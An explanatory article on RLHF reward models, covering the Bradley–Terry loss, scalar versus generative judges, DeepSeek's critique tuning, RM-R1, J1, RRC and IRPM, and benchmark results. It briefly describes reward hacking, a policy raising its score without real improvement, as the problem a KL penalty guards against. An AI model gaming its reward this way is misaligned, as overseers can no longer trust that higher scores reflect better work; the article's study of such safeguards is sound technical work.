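# Scalar reward models and generative judges in reinforcement learning from human feedback

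## How human comparisons become a reward score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce responses that people prefer. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model so that its outputs earn more of a numerical reward. In a video game, the reward is the score, which the game computes. An explanation has no built-in score for helpfulness, and paying people to grade every response in a training run would cost far too much. RLHF therefore trains a second model, called the reward model, to grade responses in their place. The language model that learns from these rewards is called the policy.

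For years, the usual stand-in for human judgment was a scalar reward model, a language model with a numerical output layer that assigns one number to a prompt and response and writes no text. Since about 2023, developers have also used generative judges, language models that write out a score or verdict, often after some reasoning. Critics say that scalar models are less accurate on some kinds of tasks than others, favor long, polished responses, have trouble with matters of taste, and gain little from extra computation. The evidence is mixed. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, a paper from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argued for judges, but the scalar model they trained for comparison beat every judge in their results on tasks with checkable answers.

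### The training loop

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI gave the best-known description of the loop in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They used the loop to turn GPT-3, which only continued text, into a set of instruction-following models called InstructGPT. About 40 contractors supplied the human data, starting with good answers to prompts, which GPT-3 learned to imitate.

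Contractors next ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. From the rankings for about 33,000 prompts, the reward model learned to predict which of two responses a contractor would prefer. In the last stage, the policy answered about 31,000 more prompts, which had no human labels. The reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) changed the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward included a penalty that grew as the policy's word probabilities moved away from those of the model it started from. This penalty guards against reward hacking, in which the policy raises its score without improving what the score was meant to measure. Developers can then collect new comparisons of the improved policy's responses and repeat the process.

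Researchers first used this method in 2017, on simulated robots and Atari games. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied it to text, with raters picking the best of four responses. It warned that most such choices have no unambiguous right answer. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) applied the method to summaries, and InstructGPT (2022) extended it to prompts written by OpenAI's customers.

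The contractors who supplied InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, and a separate group agreed on 77.3%. Reward models predicted the choices of the raters they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy, and those of raters they had never seen with 69.6%. Because raters disagree, 72.4% accuracy does not mean the models misjudged more than a quarter of the pairs. If two raters agree on 72.6% of pairs, a model that always picked the majority's choice would match a single rater's label only about 73% to 84% of the time. The figure is 73% if raters split evenly on some pairs and all agree on the rest, and 84% if the disagreement is spread evenly over all pairs. Some of the disagreement is noise, which pooling labels can reduce. In the summarization study, taking the most common label among three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

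### The Bradley–Terry loss

Raters choose between responses, but training the policy requires numerical rewards. The usual way to convert choices into rewards is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things that people have compared two at a time. *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on RLHF, gives the derivation.

Suppose that each response has a hidden strength, a positive number, and that the chance of a rater preferring response A to response B is A's share of their combined strength:

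P(A over B) = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

A neural network's output can be any number, positive or negative, so write each strength as e raised to a score. With a for the score of A and b for the score of B, the formula becomes

P(A over B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

Dividing top and bottom by e^a gives

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

This is the logistic function of a − b. The probability is one half when the scores are equal and approaches one as a − b increases.

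Training looks for the scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The probability of a whole set of independent choices is the product of the separate probabilities. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns the search for a maximum into the search for a minimum. For one comparison in which the rater chose A, the loss is therefore

loss = −ln P(A over B) = ln(1 + e^(b − a))

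If the model scores response A at 2.0 and response B at 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the predicted probability that the rater prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−1.5), or about 0.82. The loss is about 0.20 if the rater chooses A and about 1.70 if the rater chooses B, which has a predicted probability of only 0.18. The size of the gradient on the scores is proportional to one minus the predicted probability of the rater's choice, so it is more than four times as large when the rater chooses B.

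Adding 10 to both scores makes them 12.0 and 10.5, but the difference is still 1.5, so the probability and the loss don't change. The same holds for any constant, and raters compare only responses to the same prompt, so the loss doesn't determine how the scale for one prompt relates to the scale for another. A score of 2.0 therefore has no absolute meaning, and a story that scores 2.0 is not necessarily better than a proof that scores 1.0. The gap between the scores of two responses to the same prompt is meaningful because it is the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers the higher-scoring response.

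Raw reward scores reveal little on their own, as an example from *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) shows. A scalar model scored three answers to a prompt about Schrödinger's cat. The correct answer, which named quantum superposition, scored 4.48. The same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition", which makes it false, scored 4.47, and a longer version of the false sentence scored 4.66. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, these scores give the correct answer a 50.2% chance of being preferred to the short false answer, and the longer false answer a 54.5% chance of being preferred to the correct one.

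The floating scale does little harm when training the policy, because adding the same constant to the score of every possible response to a prompt doesn't favor any of them. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their reward model's output so that the contractors' own answers averaged zero. The floating scale does cause problems when someone compares scores across prompts, for instance by keeping every training example that scores above 3. Developers can also train a scalar model on absolute ratings, using squared error, or on right-and-wrong labels, and these targets fix the scale of its output.

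The loss also omits how strongly the rater preferred one response over the other. For Llama 2, Meta tried to include this by adding a term that pushed the two scores further apart when the rater had marked a stronger preference. According to Lambert, Meta dropped the term in Llama 3 because the gains had shrunk.

No set of scores can reproduce a cycle of preferences, in which people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The scores would have to satisfy a > b, b > c and c > a, which is impossible. This is the main objection in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) to giving each response a single score. A group of raters can produce such a cycle even if each rater is consistent, because different raters may care about different things.

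### The numerical output layer

An ordinary language model reads text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes an activation, a list of thousands of numbers, at each token. Its last layer turns that activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary to predict the next one. To make a scalar reward model, developers replace this layer with a much smaller one that has a single output. The new layer computes the reward by multiplying each number in the activation by a weight and adding up the results, usually with a constant.

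The layer usually takes as input the activation at the final token of the response. These models process text from left to right, so only the final token's activation can draw on the whole prompt and response. Training with the Bradley–Terry loss normally adjusts the underlying network as well as the new layer, so the final activation comes to encode the differences between preferred and rejected responses in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

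A scalar reward model gives a score without a reason. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) puts this opacity first among the limitations of such models. But the layer that produces the score has direct access to the activation, including any hidden features (information that predicts quality but that the model might never state in a written critique).

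### Scoring one response or choosing between two

A scalar reward model learns from pairs of responses, but once trained it can score a single response, which is called pointwise scoring. A pairwise reward model takes two responses together and predicts which is better, and it cannot score one response alone. The two are easy to confuse because nearly every scalar model is trained on pairwise data, even though it scores each response separately.

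To rank 100 responses, a pointwise model runs 100 times, once per response, and sorts the results. A pairwise model that compares each response with every other needs 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 comparisons, where dividing by 2 avoids counting each pair twice. A knockout tournament finds a winner in 99 comparisons, but the result is reliable only if the verdicts are consistent. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the winner depends on which responses are compared first.

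For InstructGPT, one contractor's ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs, and the reward model needs only nine runs to score them all. Ouyang and colleagues found that they had to process all the pairs from a prompt together as one batch. When they shuffled the pairs in among the rest as separate examples, each response came up repeatedly and the model overfitted, fitting its training examples at the expense of new ones.

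A pairwise model sees both responses, so it can look for the one line where two proofs diverge, and it can represent cyclic preferences. But PPO needs a number for each response, so the model's verdicts must first be converted into scores, for example by counting how often a response beats others to the same prompt.

A generative judge can score responses individually (pointwise) or compare them in pairs. The judge built by Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek reads all the candidate responses at once, then gives each a whole number from 1 to 10. This is still pointwise scoring, since every response gets its own score.

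### Scalar, semi-scalar and generative

Suppose a prompt asks for 17 × 24 and the response is 418. A scalar reward model might return −1.3. A generative judge might write that 17 × 24 is 408, so the response is wrong and deserves 2 out of 10. A short program then extracts the 2 from the text. Some judges are ordinary chat models with suitable instructions, and others have had special training. A semi-scalar reward model combines the two approaches by writing a critique and then outputting a number from a numerical layer or a token probability. It could write the same correction as the judge, then answer whether the response is correct by giving a probability of 0.04 that the next word is "Yes".

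*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an example of each semi-scalar design. GenRM generates step-by-step reasoning about a mathematical answer and derives its reward from the probabilities of words such as "Yes" and "No". CLoud writes a critique using the ordinary text-producing layer and produces the score using an added numerical layer.

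A scalar model normally returns the same number each time it scores the same prompt and response, so running it again adds no information. A judge can write a different critique on each run and may reach a different score. Developers can combine several of these scores into one reward, but writing the extra critiques takes more time.

Researchers have not settled on names for these families. Both Pan and colleagues and the survey that describes GenRM and CLoud class the semi-scalar designs as generative. A claim that generative models perform best can therefore rest partly on results from models that would be semi-scalar under the DeepSeek paper's classification. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) adds an "implicit" type, in which the reward comes from the policy's own word probabilities, without a separate reward model.

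### Verifiable and subjective tasks

A task is verifiable if its answers can be checked with a rule, a test or a known solution. The standard examples are mathematics problems with known results and code that must pass a set of tests. On subjective tasks, such as creative writing, competent people can disagree, and no check can resolve the disagreement.

When a task has a known solution, a program that compares the answer with that solution is often better than a reward model, because it takes less compute and is harder to exploit. Without a known solution, a reward model can still score an answer to a question that nobody has solved yet, or choose among several answers while a user is waiting. Verifiable tasks are also useful for testing reward models, because the check provides a label that doesn't depend on anyone's preferences.

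Many prompts fall between checkable tasks and matters of opinion, and some contain both. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin et al., 2025) added constraints to real users' prompts, such as a ban on the letter "u". If the prompt asks for a poem, a short program can check that the poem obeys the ban, but its quality is still a matter of opinion.

A reward model that scores 70% against checked answers got 30% of them wrong. If it scores 70% against people's votes, it may have been wrong less often, because some votes went against what most people would have chosen.

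### The benchmarks

The real test of a reward model is how well a policy trained with it performs. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* that this test is prohibitively expensive because it requires training a new language model every time. Researchers mostly rely instead on benchmarks, which are collections of responses where someone has already decided which ones are better. Seven benchmarks recur in the debate over scalar models and judges.

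- *RewardBench* (2024) offers one chosen and one rejected response to each prompt, across chat, reasoning and safety.
- RewardBench 2, from Malik and colleagues, has 1,865 prompts in six domains and mostly asks for the one right response among four, so that guessing scores 25%.
- PPE Preference, one half of the benchmark by Frick and colleagues, holds 16,038 pairs on which visitors to the website Chatbot Arena voted.
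- PPE Correctness, the other half, holds 2,555 prompts from five benchmarks with checkable answers, with 32 responses to each.
- RMB, by Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024), covers helpfulness and harmlessness in 49 everyday scenarios, with labels from GPT-4.
- RM-Bench, the source of the Schrödinger example, pairs correct responses with subtly wrong ones and varies the length and formatting of both.
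- JudgeBench, by Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), consists of hard pairs in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, in which one response is objectively correct.

The source of the labels can affect comparisons between scalar models and judges. RMB's labels come from GPT-4 acting as a generative judge, so the benchmark may favour judges that resemble GPT-4. When Zhou and colleagues checked a sample of 200 pairs, human annotators agreed with GPT-4 on 75.4% of the helpfulness pairs and 78.0% of the harmlessness pairs. PPE Correctness doesn't carry this risk, but its 32 responses per prompt make 496 pairs, which is a lot for a pairwise judge to compare. Frick and colleagues therefore drew five pairs from each prompt, each with one correct and one incorrect response, and scored both judges and scalar models on those pairs.

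The age of a result also matters, because the judges tested in 2024 were much weaker than current ones. That year, Tan and colleagues found that many strong models, including GPT-4o, did only slightly better than random guessing on JudgeBench. *JudgeProfile* (2026) lists two results for each judge it tested, and the lower one for Qwen 3.6-27B, a fairly small model, is 87.0%. The benchmarks themselves remain in use, and *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) still describes RewardBench 2, PPE, RMB and JudgeBench as tests for reward models.

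## How a generative judge produces a reward

In the simplest design, a chat model receives the user's prompt and two responses labeled A and B, writes an assessment, and ends with the letter of the response it judges better. The letter doesn't show how close the two responses were in quality.

Telling the model to reason before it answers improves its judgments considerably. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, as a judge without any further training. The test used pairs of responses from UltraFeedback, a large set of general instructions with preference labels. By majority vote over 32 attempts, the model agreed with 52.25% of the labels when it named a winner immediately, barely better than chance, and 67.75% when it reasoned first. A scalar model trained on UltraFeedback preferences still did better, reaching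 73% to 74%.

One example shows the kind of mistake that training can remove. A user asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. One response names a dolphin and a shark, and the other lists sharks, whales and dolphins. The untrained judge praised the longer list as more comprehensive. A trained version of the same model chose the shorter response because the user had asked for two.

### The probability of a verdict

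A verdict alone doesn't show how close the model came to writing the opposite one. A developer can keep this information by using the probability of the verdict token as the score.

Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, did this for single solutions to reasoning problems. The judge reads a problem and a solution, followed by a question asking whether the answer is correct. Its score is

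score = P("Yes" | problem, solution, question)

For training, they placed "Yes" after correct solutions and "No" after incorrect ones, and minimized −ln P(right word), the ordinary loss for predicting the next token. They also mixed in correct solutions for the model to imitate, so that it learned to solve problems and to check them at the same time. So far the judge is close to a scalar model, since one pass through the network gives one number. Unlike a scalar model, though, it can still write. In the reasoning version it first writes a check of the solution, and the score becomes

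score = P("Yes" | problem, solution, check, question)

This is the semi-scalar design called GenRM.

Good checks to train on are hard to get. If a model writes checks and the developer keeps those that end in the right verdict, many bad ones remain, because a guess between "Yes" and "No" is right half the time. Zhang and colleagues therefore showed the model a correct reference solution while it wrote the checks, then left the solution out when they trained the judge.

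In one test problem, a man cancels a $60 cable package and buys three streaming services. Netflix costs $10, and Hulu and Disney Plus cost $10 each, with 20% off for buying both, so he saves $34. The solution being graded prices the Hulu and Disney Plus bundle at $8 instead of $16 and gets $42. A verifier with a numerical output gave this solution a score of 0.999. The reasoning judge recalculated the bundle's price, found the error, and gave the solution an average score of 0.0015 over several written checks. On a harder problem, where the solution contained an algebra error, the verifier's score was 0.827 and the judge's was 0.438, only just low enough to mark the solution wrong. Zhang and colleagues picked these cases to illustrate their method, and two cases can't show how often a written check helps.

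Mahan and colleagues applied the same idea to pairs, using the probability of the letter that names the winner. To reward a single new response, they compared it with a reference response and took the log-odds:

reward = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the probability that the new response beats the reference. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this reward is the difference between the two responses' scores.

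They also tried to improve the judge's reasoning by training it on its own judgments. The model wrote many judgments, and the preference labels showed which had reached the right verdict. Training on the correct ones alone left accuracy on UltraFeedback at 67.4%, no better than before. Accuracy rose to 73.9% when they trained the model to make reasoning that led to a right verdict more probable relative to reasoning that led to a wrong one. The judge evidently needed to learn from its mistakes as well, which later judges do through reinforcement learning.

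The probability a judge assigns to a verdict can also serve as the reward, without any written reasoning. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) used this method for subjects beyond mathematics and code, giving the judge a reference answer and rewarding the policy with this probability.

### A critique followed by a number

*Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (Ankner, Paul and colleagues, 2024) introduces CLoud, a reward model that writes a critique of a response before its numerical layer outputs a reward, so that it doesn't have to judge the response in a single pass through the network. CLoud was more accurate on RewardBench than classic reward models built on the same Llama 3 base models, by 4.65 percentage points at 8 billion parameters and 5.84 points at 70 billion.

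The quality of the critiques is a weak point, because nothing ensures that they are correct. *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* describes a later model, Critic-RM, that filters its own critiques before learning to write critiques and predict rewards together. Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek had the same problem when they rebuilt CLoud as a baseline. They couldn't discard the critiques that led to wrong scores, because the model can't produce scores until its numerical layer is trained. They ended up with one model to write the critique and another to produce the score.

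In a rebuilt version of CLoud, several critiques sampled for the same response differed a lot, but the scores hardly changed. The layer that produces the score may have relied mostly on the response itself and only slightly on the critique. If so, the written reasons are a poor guide to why a response received its score.

### Self-Principled Critique Tuning

Liu and colleagues call the procedure for training DeepSeek's own judge Self-Principled Critique Tuning.

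The judge's instructions list four general criteria: following instructions, usefulness, level of detail and relevance. They ask the judge to add criteria that suit the particular prompt, which the paper calls principles, and to give each a weight. The judge then analyzes the responses and gives each an overall score from 1 to 10. In symbols, with x for the prompt and y₁ to yₙ for the responses:

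principles ~ judge(x, y₁, …, yₙ)

critique ~ judge(x, y₁, …, yₙ, principles)

S₁, …, Sₙ = the scores extracted from the critique

The sign ~ means the judge samples the text, so another run may produce different principles. A single model writes all of the text in one run.

Suppose a user asks for a two-sentence apology to a neighbor for a loud party. Response 1 apologizes in two sentences and promises to end the next party by ten. Response 2 spends five sentences explaining that it was a birthday. An invented judgment might read:

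> Specific criteria: accepts responsibility (40%), keeps to two sentences (30%), offers to put things right (30%).
>
> Analysis: Response 1 admits fault, keeps to the length and makes a concrete offer. Response 2 mostly makes excuses and is too long.
>
> Scores: 9, 3

The idea of writing principles came from a small experiment. GPT-4o wrote principles for test prompts and scored the responses, and the researchers kept the principles that had led to correct scores. With these principles, Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, improved from 59.1% to 68.0% accuracy on the difficult chat questions in RewardBench. Gemma reached 64.0% with principles it wrote itself, while GPT-4o did not improve with its own unfiltered principles. The filter used the correct answers to the test questions, so the 68.0% suggests how much good principles might help, rather than how accurate a judge could be unaided.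 Training has to teach the judge to write good principles when nobody can check them against the answer.

#### Fine-tuning on filtered judgments

The first training stage gets the judge to produce sensible judgments in the right format. An existing model, DeepSeek-V2.5, judged each set of responses three times. A judgment counted as correct if the response with the best known label received a strictly higher score than every other response:

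S_best > Sᵢ for every other response i

A tie therefore counts as a mistake. Liu and colleagues discarded the incorrect judgments. They also dropped any item whose three judgments were all correct, because it was too easy.

The model rarely judged the hardest items correctly. For these, the researchers could add the right answer to the prompt as a hint and ask for one more judgment, which they kept if the scores agreed with the hint. With a hint, however, the model sometimes took a shortcut in its critique, especially on reasoning tasks.

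The filtered set contained 186,000 judgments. The judge started from a base model that had not learned to follow instructions, so the researchers also trained it on about 1.07 million general instruction examples.

#### Reinforcement learning on the judge

In the second stage the judge itself becomes the model that reinforcement learning trains. It writes principles, a critique and scores for an item, and a simple rule pays a reward:

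r = +1 if the best response has the strictly highest score

r = −1 otherwise

Some training items contain a single response to a verifiable question. The judge scores that response 0 or 1 and receives a reward of +1 if the score matches the known label.

The training algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO that compares several outputs for the same input. The judge writes four judgments of each item, and each judgment's advantage is its reward relative to the group:

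Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

If three judgments are right and one is wrong, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and −1. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is about 0.87, so each correct judgment has an advantage of about 0.58 and the wrong one has an advantage of about −1.73. Training makes the text of the correct judgments somewhat more probable and the text of the wrong one much less probable. When all four are right, every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing about accuracy from the item. Easy items are therefore worth removing, and Liu and colleagues removed those that a smaller DeepSeek model judged correctly in all three attempts.

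For each token of a judgment, the full objective to maximize is

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A) − β × KL

where ρ is the token's probability under the current judge divided by its probability when the judgment was sampled. Clipping limits how much one update can gain by changing that probability. The KL term (for Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the same kind of penalty that kept InstructGPT close to its starting model, and β sets its size. Of the four values they tried, from 0 to 0.08, Liu and colleagues found the largest the most stable. With too small a penalty, the judge tended to collapse on some kinds of prompt, such as the harmlessness questions in RMB.

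Ablation tests, which remove one component at a time, give some idea of what each stage contributes. Before either stage, the judge averaged 66.1% on four sets of benchmark questions. Training on filtered judgments alone raised this to 68.8%, reinforcement learning alone to 68.7%, and both together to 69.9%. Leaving the principles out of the full judge lowered its average to 67.5%.

The +1 and −1 rule is easy to apply to any preference dataset, but it ignores the size of the gap between scores, so scores of 9 and 3 earn the same reward as 9 and 8. With more than two responses, it also ignores the order below first place. Only the descriptions in the judge's instructions therefore tie a score of 9 to an absolute standard.

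The reward also doesn't depend on whether the critique is true. In one of the paper's examples, two programs compute a number sequence, and only the second is correct. The judge called a correct formula in the second program a mistake and gave both programs 8. That tie would earn −1. If the judge had given the first program 7 and the second 8 with the same false critique, it would have earned +1.

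### Judges that learn to reason before a verdict

Several groups in 2025 and 2026 trained judges similarly, with more emphasis on long reasoning. One motive was that judges do well on relatively simple matters such as chat quality but struggle when responses contain substantial reasoning, as Xu, Zhou and colleagues describe in *J4R*. The new judges mostly share the basic reward, which depends on whether the verdict matches a known label. They differ in where the labels come from, how the judge learns to reason before reinforcement learning starts, and what it outputs.

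*RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces a pairwise judge that first classifies the prompt as chat or reasoning. For a chat prompt, the judge writes a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria, and compares the two responses against it. For a reasoning prompt, the judge solves the problem itself and then checks both responses against its solution. In either case, it ends by naming the better response, A or B.

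Training began with distillation, in which one model learns to imitate the output of a stronger one. Models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet received pairs of responses along with the correct choice and wrote reasoning to justify it. Ordinary instruction-following models learned the procedure from about 8,700 of these examples. They then trained with GRPO, receiving a reward of +1 for the right verdict and −1 for the wrong one, with a KL penalty. Chen and colleagues skipped distillation for versions built on models that already reasoned at length, but found that reinforcement learning alone didn't bring out an ordinary model's full ability to reason as a judge.

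The best version of the judge, with 32 billion parameters, averaged 81.5% across RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB, against 78.8% for the best scalar model in the comparison, which had 70 billion. The judge's whole advantage came from RM-Bench, where it scored 83.9% and the scalar model scored 70.9%; the scalar model was ahead on the other two benchmarks. The models also had different training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

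RM-R1 was trained on existing preference data, whereas *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used synthetic pairs. *J1* converted both verifiable and non-verifiable prompts into judgment tasks with known answers. For a mathematics problem, one solution can be right and the other wrong. For an open-ended prompt, a developer can make one response worse on purpose, for instance by generating it from a distorted version of the question. The pair then has a known answer, even though no check can settle which of two good poems is better. The method is cheap, but the labels are only as informative as the flaws the developer plants. According to the evaluation company LayerLens (2025), the prompts came from MATH, a set of competition problems, and WildChat, a collection of real conversations.

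J1 comes in a pairwise version, a pointwise version and a multitask version that does both. Whitehouse and colleagues report that the trained judge produces its own criteria, writes reference answers to compare the responses with, and revises its initial judgments. RM-R1 does some of this because it is instructed to.

Other judges vary the preparation or the output:

- *Think-RM (2025)* fine-tunes a model on long examples of reasoning before reinforcement learning. One version picks a winner, and another gives a grade from −3 to 3, leaving out zero, that also records how strong the preference is.
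- *ReasonGRM (2025)* starts with reinforcement learning to obtain concise reasoning, selects good examples with a measure based on how probable the model finds them, and finishes with reinforcement learning on hard pairs.
- Huang, He and colleagues, in *Think-J*, use a small curated set to start the judge's reasoning and then improve it with reinforcement learning.

A reward for the verdict alone still leaves the critique unchecked. *EnGRICH (2026)* addresses this with human-written critiques. A language model that sees neither the human critique nor the correct choice splits the judge's critique into separate claims about the responses, which can then be matched against the human critique. The model is instructed to keep vague praise and unsupported assertions in the list, so weak reasons stay visible even when the verdict is correct.

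### From rankings to rewards

RM-R1 outputs only which of two responses is better, and policy training can't use that directly. The usual solution is to have the judge compare each response with a reference response and use the probability that it prefers the new response as the reward, but this works badly for judges that reason.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, trained a scalar model and a generative judge from the same small Llama model on the same preference data. The judge was clearly more accurate at picking the better response on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, but most of the difference disappeared when they used each to train a policy.

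When a generative judge reasons before giving its verdict, the probability of that verdict doesn't measure how much better the preferred response is. Suppose a judge has just written that response A is slightly clearer than response B. It is then almost certain to choose A, perhaps with a probability of 0.99. The probability would be about the same if the judge had written that B was wrong from start to finish, because in both cases the reasoning has already settled the verdict. Removing the reasoning restores some variation in the probabilities, but the judge loses the thinking that made it accurate.

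#### Counting wins

Ranking-based Reward Construction, the RRC of the title, ignores the probabilities and counts wins. In its first form, the judge compares the policy's responses to a prompt with one another, and each response earns

reward = α × (number of other responses it beats)

where α is a scaling factor. Four responses with a consistent ranking earn 3α, 2α, α and 0. The judge can vote several times on each comparison to reduce noise. If the verdicts form a cycle, an algorithm looks for a ranking that overrides as few votes as possible.

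Win counts preserve the order of the responses, except where the judge makes errors. Wang and colleagues argue that the counts also preserve the size of the gaps between responses, but this is doubtful. A consistent ranking of four responses always gives counts of 3, 2, 1 and 0, whether the responses are nearly identical or range from excellent to useless.

The second form of RRC does better on this point. It compares each response with a fixed set of anchors, which are responses from a reference model that doesn't change during training:

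reward = α × (number of anchors it beats)

Two nearly identical responses will usually beat the same anchors and earn similar rewards, while an excellent response will beat several more anchors than a poor one.

Wang and colleagues introduce anchors partly to save work. With m responses and n anchors, using anchors takes fewer comparisons than comparing all possible pairs of responses only if n is less than (m − 1)/2. For example, comparing eight responses in all possible pairs takes 28 comparisons, while comparing each of them with eight anchors takes 64.

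The method improved the policy's score on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic test of chat responses. A policy that learned from verdict probabilities scored 35.8%, compared with 33.2% for one that learned from a scalar model. Using win counts raised the score to 38.7%, and using anchors raised it to 39.4%. Taking eight votes on every anchor comparison raised it to 41.3%, so some of the total gain came from extra computation.

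#### Teaching a judge to score responses alone

*IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, ICML 2026) trains a judge to read a single response, write a critique and give a score. The judge can then be used to train a policy without comparing responses. Training the judge is difficult because most human labels compare two responses and don't include a target score for either.

Intergroup Relative Preference Modeling gets around this by comparing groups of scores. For each labeled pair, the judge scores the preferred response four times and the rejected response four times, always seeing just one of them. Each judgment of the preferred response earns

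+1 if its score > (mean score of the rejected response) + δ, and −1 otherwise

and each judgment of the rejected response earns

+1 if its score < (mean score of the preferred response) − δ, and −1 otherwise

The margin δ is 0 when the human label is "better" and 1 when it is "much better". The researchers left out weaker preferences because including them had made the judge less accurate.

Suppose δ is 0, the preferred response receives scores of 8, 7, 9 and 6, and the rejected response receives 5, 7, 4 and 8. The means are 7.5 and 6. For the preferred response, the judgments that gave scores of 8, 7 and 9 receive a reward of +1, and the one that gave 6 receives −1. For the rejected response, the judgments that gave 5, 7 and 4 receive +1, and the one that gave 8 receives −1. GRPO then compares the four judgments of each response with one another, and a small penalty discourages badly formatted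 output.

The approach started from the Bradley–Terry model. Because the judge's scores vary from run to run, the probability that the preferred response wins becomes an average over pairs of sampled scores:

P(preferred over rejected) ≈ average of 1 / (1 + e^(s_r − s_p))

where s_p is a score for the preferred response and s_r one for the rejected response. Using this average directly as the reward made training collapse. It keeps paying the judge to push the scores further apart after their order is already right, and GRPO's normalization magnifies the differences, so the scores run to the extremes. The +1 and −1 version stops paying for a wider gap once a score has cleared the threshold.

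With the same 21,000 training pairs and the same 32-billion-parameter base model, this judge averaged 77.1% on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, compared with 77.7% for a pairwise judge and 71.6% for a scalar model. The shared data and base model make this better evidence for generative judges than the RM-R1 comparison, though it covers only two benchmarks.

An 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote a critique before scoring was 2.4 points more accurate than a version that gave only a score, a modest gain. When GPT-5 read the critiques and guessed the scores, its guesses had a correlation of 0.89 with the real ones. This shows that the critiques and scores agree, but not that the judge based its scores on the critiques.

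The new judge saves time in policy training. It runs eight times for eight responses to a prompt, whereas RRM, a pairwise judge that Song and colleagues tested, needed 32 comparisons because it matched each response against four others. Compared with RM-R1, the new judge cut the time spent on rewards from 560 to 210 seconds per training step. It took 22 hours longer to train but saved 61 hours of policy training.

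Song and colleagues describe the scores as comparable across sets of candidates. A response's score doesn't depend on which other responses the policy writes, whereas a judge that reads them all together, like DeepSeek's, doesn't guarantee this. But as with the Bradley–Terry loss, training only compares responses to the same prompt, so scores for different prompts need not share a scale.

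## Why accuracy varies from domain to domain

A single accuracy figure for a reward model is an average over many kinds of prompt, so two models with the same figure can fail on different kinds. This matters in policy training because if a reward model ranks responses to harmful requests at random, the policy learns nothing reliable about when to refuse, however accurate the model is on other prompts. A reward model that has high accuracy on some kinds of prompt and low accuracy on others is said to have domain bias. Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek claimed that scalar, pairwise and semi-scalar models have much more domain bias than generative judges.

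### The DeepSeek comparison

The evidence comes from five reward models built on the same network, Gemma 2 27B. DeepSeek-BTRM is a scalar model with the Bradley–Terry loss, and DeepSeek-PairRM is a pairwise model that outputs one number, whose sign shows which response is preferred. The rebuilt version of CLoud is semi-scalar. The other two, LLM-as-a-Judge and DeepSeek-GRM, are generative judges. LLM-as-a-Judge compares two responses in writing, and DeepSeek-GRM is trained with Self-Principled Critique Tuning.

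All five models learned from the same pool of preference data, each using the parts that suited its format. BTRM, PairRM and CLoud's scoring layer used the 237,000 items from DeepSeek-GRM's reinforcement learning stage, minus those with a single response. DeepSeek-GRM also trained on its filtered judgments and more than a million general instruction examples. Without the instruction examples, its average after the first training stage fell from 68.8% to 63.3%. The comparison therefore holds the network and most of the preference labels constant, but DeepSeek-GRM had much more training of other kinds.

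| Model | Type | RewardBench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-BTRM | Scalar | 81.7* | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6* |
| DeepSeek-PairRM | Pairwise | 87.1* | 65.8 | 64.8 | 58.2 | 69.0* |
| CLoud | Semi-scalar | 82.0 | 67.1 | 62.4 | 63.4 | 68.7 |
| LLM-as-a-Judge | Generative, pairwise | 83.4 | 64.2 | 58.8 | 64.8 | 67.8 |
| DeepSeek-GRM | Generative, pointwise | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |

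*Percentages, without voting. The starred figures may be wrong, for the reason given below.*

A model's shortfall from the best of the five on each benchmark is a better guide to its domain bias than its raw scores, which also depend on how difficult each benchmark is. BTRM's largest shortfall is 11.1 points and PairRM's is 10.8, both on RMB, while DeepSeek-GRM's is 6.9, on PPE Correctness. DeepSeek-GRM, the generative judge, is therefore uneven too, though less so than the scalar and pairwise models. CLoud is the most even of the five by this measure, never more than 5.6 points behind, although Liu and colleagues count semi-scalar models like it among the biased ones.

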